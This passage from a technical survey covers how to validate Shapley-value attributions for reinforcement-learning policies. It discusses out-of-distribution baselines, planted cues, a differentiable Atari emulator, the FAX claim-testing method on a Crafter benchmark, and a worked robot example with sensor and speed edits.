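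Validity depends on the robot's training. If states with only one sensor on were common in training, switching off the other sensor produces a familiar state. If *b* always copied *a*, the same edit produces a state that never occurred in training. Madsen and colleagues say that perturbation methods such as SHAP violate validity because their baselines lie outside the training distribution. This is true of many baselines, including arbitrary masks in language models, but not of every use of Shapley values. For example, having both sensors off is probably the robot's most common state.

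The language model Steerling-8B learns by restoring hidden tokens, so a hidden token is already a familiar input when someone calculates an attribution. An engineer could do something similar by hiding sensors at random while training a policy. The resulting policy would respond meaningfully to a missing sensor, but it might behave differently from a policy trained without hidden sensors, so this method does not help explain a policy that already exists. Even with this training, an AND robot's Shapley shares could still fail to predict what happens when one sensor turns off.

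Some invalid tests are still worth keeping. A broken sensor can put the robot in a state it never encountered in training, and running the network on that state shows correctly what it would do there. The result helps predict failures, even if it is poor evidence of how the policy makes decisions in normal operation.

### Ground truth for the machine and for the agent

Tests are easier to interpret if we know what the explanation should be, and one way to know is to plant a rule during training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. They insert known shortcuts into the training data, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut words near the top. For a policy, we could train a robot in rooms where a coloured light always marks the safe exit. The policy might still learn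 to recognise the exit in some other way, so we would have to change the light and confirm that the robot follows it before using the light to judge an explanation.

A test with a planted cue can show that a method misses an input the policy uses, but passing the test doesn't show that the method would find other kinds of dependence. Even a correct ranking of the inputs may hide how they combine, as it did for the AND and OR rules planted in the typed decision models.

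*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides a much more complex system with a fully known mechanism. It describes two software versions of the Atari 2600 games console that let gradients pass through the processor, memory and graphics. In both versions, the forward calculation matches the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games tested. The gradients are approximations, because the console's logic consists of discrete steps with no useful gradient.

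Maier and colleagues used Space Invaders to show how an attribution can fail on a known mechanism. Pushing the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero. Someone who trusted that gradient would conclude that the joystick has no effect. When they replaced the discrete position with a smooth approximation, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, and the gradients for left and right were equal in size and opposite in sign. A Shapley calculation that compared "right" with "neutral" would avoid the original mistake because it would run the console with both settings.

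This gives ground truth for the game machine. The wiring shows how a joystick movement changes the screen, but not why a trained agent chose that movement, which depends on the weights of the agent's network. Maier and colleagues say that their gradients explain the known machine and not a policy, and that they have not yet built a benchmark for explanation methods. Researchers could use the console to check whether a method works on a complicated mechanism, but the method might still fail on a neural network.

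### Claims that a language model tests for itself

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a method for automatically testing claims drawn from attributions. A language model uses several explanation tools to draft an answer to a question about a policy. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the policy on edited states. For example, to test the claim that a policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX might remove the iron from the state and check whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. The final answer keeps the claims that pass, corrects or drops those that the tests refute, and treats the rest as uncertain.

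FAX was tested on CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The benchmark has three policies trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. It also has 41 questions about why a policy acted, what it would do under other conditions, when it would take a certain action, and what it plans to do next. The tools are SHAP, a search for small changes that alter the action, a summary of important moments in the game, and direct editing of the state's 104 named features.

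To score an answer, a second use of the language model derives five predictions from it, each consisting of an edit and the action that should follow. The benchmark makes the edit and runs the policy, so the policy's behaviour, rather than the language model's opinion, determines whether a prediction is correct. The score is the fraction of correct predictions. Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller language model for all but one of the methods:

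| Source of the answer | Main score | Smaller evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools, without state editing | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Fixed workflow without tests | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | not reported |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The reflection version started from the same drafts as FAX and could also revise them, but it could not run the policy. In a separate scoring of the same drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, while reflection did no better than the unrevised drafts. Every version written by a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so fluency did not reveal the difference. This is good evidence that rewriting alone does not make an explanation faithful, and that access to the policy's actual responses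 helps.

The result is weaker evidence that the improvement comes from testing claims. Kim and colleagues point out that they did not run the other versions with the same number of extra queries and no verification step. The scoring also resembles the verification, since both involve editing the state in question and running the policy. If an answer includes the finding that the policy still collects wood after losing its pickaxe, the evaluator can propose the same edit and count an easy success. In separate tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit to predictions that copied an edit stated in the answer, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. On the tabular data, where guessing would score 0.5, FAX scored 0.70 and the same workflow without verification scored 0.71.

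Results on those datasets also show why a prediction test needs a control without an explanation. A language model with no tools had the highest score, 0.74, apparently because it could guess how a model would treat familiar facts such as a patient's glucose level. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX scored 0.71.

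We cannot tell from the study how reliable SHAP was. Kim and colleagues classified it as potentially noisy before the experiment and told the language model so in the instructions for the verification step. That step could use only state editing and the search for action-changing edits. Kim and colleagues report results by type of question, dataset and evaluator but not by tool, so we don't know how many claims came from SHAP or how often the tests refuted them. Running FAX without SHAP, or counting the refuted claims from each tool, would answer the question.

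FAX's rule for refuting a claim can also be too strict. It rejects a claim that a feature is critical if removing the feature leaves the action unchanged. It would therefore reject that claim for each of the OR robot's two sensors, even though the robot stops only because of them. Letting the language model change two features together and look for changes in the policy's estimates as well as its action would catch some of these cases. The tests are also weak for questions about plans, because each test checks only one action after an edit and a plan may involve many.

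### What people take from the numbers

Kim and colleagues used a language model to make the predictions, so their results do not show whether people would understand the policies better. People may not interpret Shapley values correctly without help. Many of the data scientists in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues did not, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports similar mistakes in published applied research. These include claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's share, or that a feature with a larger share matters more to the phenomenon being predicted.

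User studies in reinforcement learning have often asked people for their opinions of explanations. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 31 students about saliency videos of Atari agents, and a 2023 questionnaire about coloured bars that marked important moments in a game. More recently, *ReShap* asked people to rate how clear and trustworthy its simplified policies were. Ratings like these can help someone design a better display, but people may rate an explanation as clear and trustworthy even when it is wrong.

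A more informative study would show participants a decision and its Shapley values, change one input, and ask them to predict the new action before they see it. A control group would make the same predictions without the values. The AND, OR and additive robots would suit this test because they have the same Shapley values but respond differently if *a* fails. Participants who saw only those values and the original probability could not tell which robot they had, however well they understood the method. If they gave confident answers anyway, the study would have directly measured the risk of false confidence when people use Shapley values to predict a policy's actions.

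### A check on the robot

Suppose the engineer wants to claim that the original robot relies more on *a* than on *b*. She should first record how she obtained the shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for this purpose, which we can fill in for the robot:

| Item | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Model and output | trained policy, probability of stopping |
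| Features and display | two on–off sensors, signed shares |
| Baseline | both sensors off |
| Removal rule | set an absent sensor to "off" |
| Coalitions used | all four |
| Axioms | efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| Approximation | none |
| Randomisation test | compare with shares from a network with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | errors under edits, and changes in the shares in similar states |
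| Known weaknesses | the effect of each sensor depends on the other |

The checklist doesn't include the claim that the shares are supposed to support, so the engineer should add it, along with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Following the pattern that Atrey and colleagues recommend, she might write: "*a* has the larger share, so the policy has learned to depend more on *a*. Switching *a* off will therefore reduce the probability of stopping more than switching *b* off will."

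This prediction cannot fail in the state she has just explained. Switching *a* off lowers the probability by 0.6 and switching *b* off lowers it by 0.3, but these drops come from the same four outputs as the shares. With two features and this removal rule, the difference between the shares always equals the difference between the drops, which here is 0.3. To test the prediction, she needs a state that did not enter the calculation.

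Suppose the policy also reads the robot's speed. The robot was moving slowly when it stopped, and the calculation kept the speed at that value for every coalition. If the claim describes the policy in general, it should also hold when the robot moves fast. The engineer writes down this prediction, edits the speed, and runs the policy with each combination of sensor readings:

| Sensors on | Probability of stopping, slow | Probability of stopping, fast |
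|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| only *a* | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| only *b* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.95 |

At high speed, switching *a* off lowers the probability by 0.05, from 0.95 to 0.9, while switching *b* off lowers it by 0.25, to 0.7. The prediction was wrong, so the general claim is too. The original shares are still correct for the slow robot. The fast robot's shares are 0.275 for *a* and 0.475 for *b*, but the engineer would have had no reason to calculate them if she had assumed that one explanation described the whole policy.

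She can read these probabilities directly from the network. If she could observe only whether the robot stopped, she would have to estimate them from repeated trials. With 100 trials in each state, she could reliably detect the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, because its standard error would be about 0.055. The gap of 0.05 between *a*'s original share and its actual effect would be much harder to detect.

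She should also check whether the robot often moved fast during training with only one sensor on. If it did not, she can still use the result to predict what this network would do if a sensor failed at high speed, but it may be weak evidence of how the robot normally decides to stop. Moving a real obstacle would test normal operation more directly, as long as she records whether both sensor readings change. She can report that *a* matters more than *b* at the slow speed and less at the fast one, but she has not tested the speeds in between.
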